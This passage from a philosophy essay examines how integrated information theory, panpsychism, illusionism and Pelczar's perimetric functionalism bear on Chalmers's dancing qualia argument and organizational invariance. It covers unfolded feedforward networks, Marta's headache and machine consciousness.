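Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, conflicts with Chalmers less obviously because it doesn't tie consciousness to any material. According to IIT, consciousness depends on how the parts of a physical system affect one another. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much information the system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. In a feedforward system, signals travel from input to output and never return, so Φ is zero and the system isn't conscious. A recurrent system has loops, so its Φ can be greater than zero.

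A feedforward network can nevertheless do anything a recurrent one does within a limited time. Component B of the lamp device is a simple loop, because its next state depends on its present one. For a run of 100 ticks, an engineer could replace B with a row of 100 copies. Each copy would work out B's state for one tick and pass it to the next copy, and the lamp would follow each copy in turn. The lamp would behave as before, although no copy would affect itself. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch accept that a feedforward system that reproduced a human brain's behaviour in this way would be a "perfect" zombie, which behaves just as we do but has no experience.

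*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses these pairs of networks against IIT and similar theories. Experiments on consciousness rely on what people report or do, and the two networks would report and do the same things. Researchers can't treat a pattern of brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because they are trying to find out which activity gives rise to it. So if supporters of IIT allow that the feedforward network might be conscious, their theory is false, and if they say it isn't, no experiment can test the theory.

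One of their examples comes close to Chalmers's. Surgeons replace the parts of a brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that produces the same outputs as the original tissue from the same inputs. The rest of the brain works normally, and the person still says how lovely the rain sounds. If we add a switch between the implant and the original tissue, IIT implies that the person's experience of sound can change each time we flip it, while their reports stay the same.

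Doerig and colleagues also describe something like inverted qualia. An engineer inserts a recurrent network into the middle of a feedforward one, followed by layers that undo its effect on the signals. The output doesn't change, but according to IIT, the system now has whatever experience belongs to the inserted network, so it might smell ham while reporting that it sees a cat.

Supporters of IIT accept such cases. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) distinguishes what a system does from what it is like to be that system, and holds that two systems can do the same things but differ in experience. Supporters of the theory therefore have to reject the noticing principle, which step 9 relies on.

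This doesn't yet contradict the principle of organizational invariance, because the two networks match only in input and output. They aren't functional isomorphs, since the row of copies has a hundred components where the original device had one. Recordings from inside can also tell such networks apart. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares a recurrent network of four units, with Φ of 0.28 bits, and a feedforward chain with Φ of zero. Trials that set the input and read the output at the chosen delay can't distinguish them, however many are run. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. Recordings of the parts' functional states would show no difference between Chalmers's two circuits, since each chip goes through the same sequence of states as the corresponding neuron.

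According to *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, unrolled feedforward systems also tend to diverge from their recurrent originals after an intervention, whereas functional isomorphs must still match.

Other pairs are harder to tell apart. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes feedforward systems that are no larger than the recurrent systems they imitate. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* compares three systems, each with three units, that go through equivalent sequences of overall states although their units interact differently. A simpler example is a pair of machines, each with a lamp and two units, A and B, which are on (1) or off (0).

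| Tick | First machine (A, B) | Second machine (A, B) | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Off |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | Lit |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Off |

After the fourth tick, both machines return to their starting states. In the first, A copies B's last state and B takes the opposite of A's last state, so each depends on the other. In the second, B reverses at every tick and A reverses whenever B's last state was on, so A never affects B. Under IIT, only the first machine is an integrated whole, because cutting a connection from A to B in the second would change nothing.

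The two machines have the same organization if we treat each as a single part with four states, but not if we divide each into two units, because their dependencies then differ. Chalmers asks only for a grain fine enough to fix a system's behavioural dispositions, and the single-part description meets that requirement. So on a literal reading of his requirement, the machines are isomorphs and IIT contradicts his principle. At the grain of individual units, which corresponds to the neurons he usually works with, they aren't isomorphs and there is no contradiction.

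At that finer grain, a supporter of IIT might agree with Chalmers about the switch. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, point out that IIT allows non-biological systems to be conscious if they have the right abstract network structure. If the chips stood in the same causal relations as the neurons they replaced, the apple might still look red.

The clearest conflict arises when one device does the work of many neurons. Chalmers extends the fading qualia argument by imagining that tiny people replace the neurons. Each person gradually takes over more neurons, keeping a written record of each neuron's state, until one person does everything. He thinks the whole system would still have the original experiences if the marks on paper depended on one another as the neurons did. A computer that simulates a colour circuit one neuron at a time is similar, and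 a fast enough one could serve as the backup circuit.

According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, digital computers might emulate anything conscious humans do without having experiences like ours, because of how they are physically organized. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) treats a brain and its digital simulation as a large-scale version of a recurrent network and its feedforward equivalent, and concludes that if IIT is true, functionalism about consciousness is false. Switching to the computer could then change the person's experience. A supporter of IIT would have to either deny step 9 or say that the simulated neurons don't depend on one another, because the processor produces every change in them. In the second case, the computer wouldn't be an isomorph, and Chalmers's principle wouldn't apply to it.

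But this second answer doesn't remove the difficulty. Step 7 is plausible mainly because the rest of the brain receives the same signals from either circuit, and it would also receive the same signals from the computer or the feedforward implant. The inner workings of the replaced circuit might contribute to the person's judgements, but this seems unlikely for a small circuit that deals only with colour. So anyone who finds the flip absurd with a true isomorph has nearly as much reason to find it absurd with the implant, which counts against IIT even though the principle covers only isomorphs.

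Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, add that if IIT is right, we can't trust reports about experience, yet IIT takes its axioms from such reports. Usher and colleagues reply that the reasoning behind the unfolding argument also counts against functionalist theories that tie consciousness to an algorithm. Different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, so these theories are untestable too if behaviour is the only evidence. They suggest testing theories on humans, using evidence from behaviour, the brain and people's own experience.

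According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), one objection to the unfolding argument is that healthy adults can confirm their reports from their own experience, while the substituted system can't. This objection works better for an entirely feedforward brain than for the switch. Before the switch is thrown, the person is a healthy adult whose experience confirms their reports. A moment later the same person says the same things just as confidently, and a supporter of IIT has to say that the confirmation is gone. Their best explanation of how that could happen is Schwitzgebel's introspection module.

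### Panpsychism and Marta's headache

Panpsychism is roughly the view that mind is a fundamental feature of the world and is found everywhere in it. Sebastián argues in *What Panpsychists Should Reject* that the reasons to accept panpsychism conflict with the reasons to accept organizational invariance, although Chalmers and others have shown sympathy for both. He discusses a modest version, on which fundamental particles have an intrinsic nature that physics doesn't describe, and this nature gives rise to consciousness when the particles are arranged in the right way.

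Part of panpsychism's appeal is that it offers an answer to an argument against materialism. We can conceive of a world that matches ours in every physical respect but contains no consciousness. If such a world is possible, the physical facts don't guarantee consciousness. A panpsychist can reply that the world we conceive of matches ours only in the structure that physics describes, and that its particles have a different intrinsic nature.

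Sebastián first asks what would happen if engineers replaced someone's neurons with very different devices that did the same job. If the person's experience disappeared or changed, organizational invariance would be false. If it stayed the same, the particles would seem to play no part in determining it, since the devices' particles could differ from the neurons' in number and arrangement as much as we like. A panpsychist might reply that intrinsic nature determines only whether there is experience, and something else determines which experience it is. But then we can conceive of a world with the same particles, including their intrinsic nature, in which red apples look blue, so panpsychism no longer answers the argument against materialism.

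A panpsychist could instead say that intrinsic nature and functional organization together determine the quality of experience. If all the particles in our world have the same nature, isomorphs here would have the same experiences, and apples could look blue to our isomorphs only in a world with different particles. But the rule for combining the particles' natures would then have to ignore almost everything about the particles except the organization they realize, which is odd for a theory that traces consciousness to the particles.

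In his second argument, Sebastián imagines Marta, who lives in a world with two physically indistinguishable kinds of particle, only one of which can give rise to consciousness. She has a terrible headache, and a switch connects the rest of her brain either to the circuit responsible for her pain or to a physical duplicate made of the other kind of particle. Her pain comes and goes as someone throws the switch, and she never notices. If we find dancing qualia absurd, we should find this absurd too, but panpsychism permits it. Our own world might be like Marta's, since the two fit the same physical description. Sebastián concludes that accepting panpsychism undermines whatever evidence we had that qualia don't dance in our world.

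His conclusion depends on whether we have to take Marta's world seriously. He compares this to relying on a clock, which may be good enough for meeting a friend, but before a very important meeting we might first have to rule out that it has stopped. He thinks a debate about panpsychism makes worlds like Marta's relevant. A panpsychist can fairly reply that a world with two kinds of particle that behave identically is needlessly complicated, but panpsychists then have to rely on simplicity to keep organizational invariance.

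Sebastián also explains why Chalmers came to prefer the fading qualia argument. Research on change blindness impressed Chalmers, and in 2010 he called the dancing argument "something less than a reductio", though he still accepted organizational invariance. In a later discussion, he said that dancing qualia require only momentary errors, which the massive switching at the time could explain. Fading qualia, he said, require huge and lasting errors.

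The explanation seems weak for Chalmers's own scenario, in which the switch doesn't disturb the signals reaching the rest of the brain. Sebastián adds that one could leave Marta connected to the painless circuit, and she would go on believing she had a terrible headache. But this turns the momentary error into a lasting one only when experience is missing, not when it is inverted.

### Illusionism

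Illusionists, such as Frankish, deny that experiences have private qualities of the kind Chalmers describes, and try to explain why we believe that they do. They reject the supposition in step 1 that the person has a red quale and the isomorph a blue one, so on their view the switch has no qualia to change. The switch also preserves the person's ability to tell colours apart, their memories and associations, and their conviction that the apple has a certain ineffable look, because by construction these are the same with either circuit.

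Illusionists therefore agree with Chalmers that isomorphs don't differ in this way, but they don't need the switch to show it. They can also use the scenario against him, since a quality that could change without affecting our judgements presumably isn't what makes us believe in it. But the dancing argument can't settle this dispute, because illusionists deny its premise that he has experiences with such qualities.

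Illusionists hold that a silicon isomorph of a person is conscious in the same sense as the person. On this view, the isomorph may have a mind much like ours, but neither it nor the person has qualia.

### Machines organized unlike brains

Chalmers says that his arguments support "some of the ambitions of artificial intelligence". They apply to silicon duplicates of people, but not to machines that are organized differently. Such a machine might have no experience, or experience quite unlike ours, and either would be consistent with the principle of organizational invariance. Chalmers leaves open which kinds of organization give rise to experience and which experiences each produces.

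Pelczar wants to draw a conclusion about many more machines. According to his view, perimetric functionalism, a brain's beliefs and other cognitive properties depend only on the states of the neurons that connect it to the body, and on how the outgoing signals depend on the incoming ones. The wiring in between makes no difference. He adds his version of the switch, in which Blocky exchanges his spreadsheet for your visual cortex, to argue that experience also depends only on these properties. An artificial neural network that worked quite differently from a brain would then have experiences like yours if it had the same inputs, outputs and dispositions.

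The disputed part is the claim about beliefs. Pelczar defends it against an example in which engineers switch a part deep inside your brain from the state it is in when you disbelieve something to the state it is in when you believe it, while altering its connections so that nothing else in your brain changes. Pelczar denies that your belief must have changed. He compares the part to a wooden dowel attached to a magnet. Twisting the dowel produces an electrical field only because it spins the magnet, so twisting a loose dowel would produce no field.

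Chalmers took a different view of Horgan's rewiring example. He thought the person could form new beliefs without being able to express them. Horgan's rewiring affects much more of the brain than Pelczar's, so someone could consistently accept both verdicts. But the larger the part of the brain whose inner workings we ignore, the less plausible it is that beliefs depend only on what happens at the brain's edges. Pelczar admits that the person's testimony couldn't settle the matter.

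Pelczar's view sets a much lower bar for machine consciousness than Chalmers's does. He doesn't think we can yet judge whether existing language models have beliefs, but he argues that we should consider the possibility. A system that takes in and produces only text has very different inputs and outputs from a human brain. Pelczar says that similar input-output properties bring correspondingly similar mental properties, but he doesn't try to say how close the resemblance has to be.
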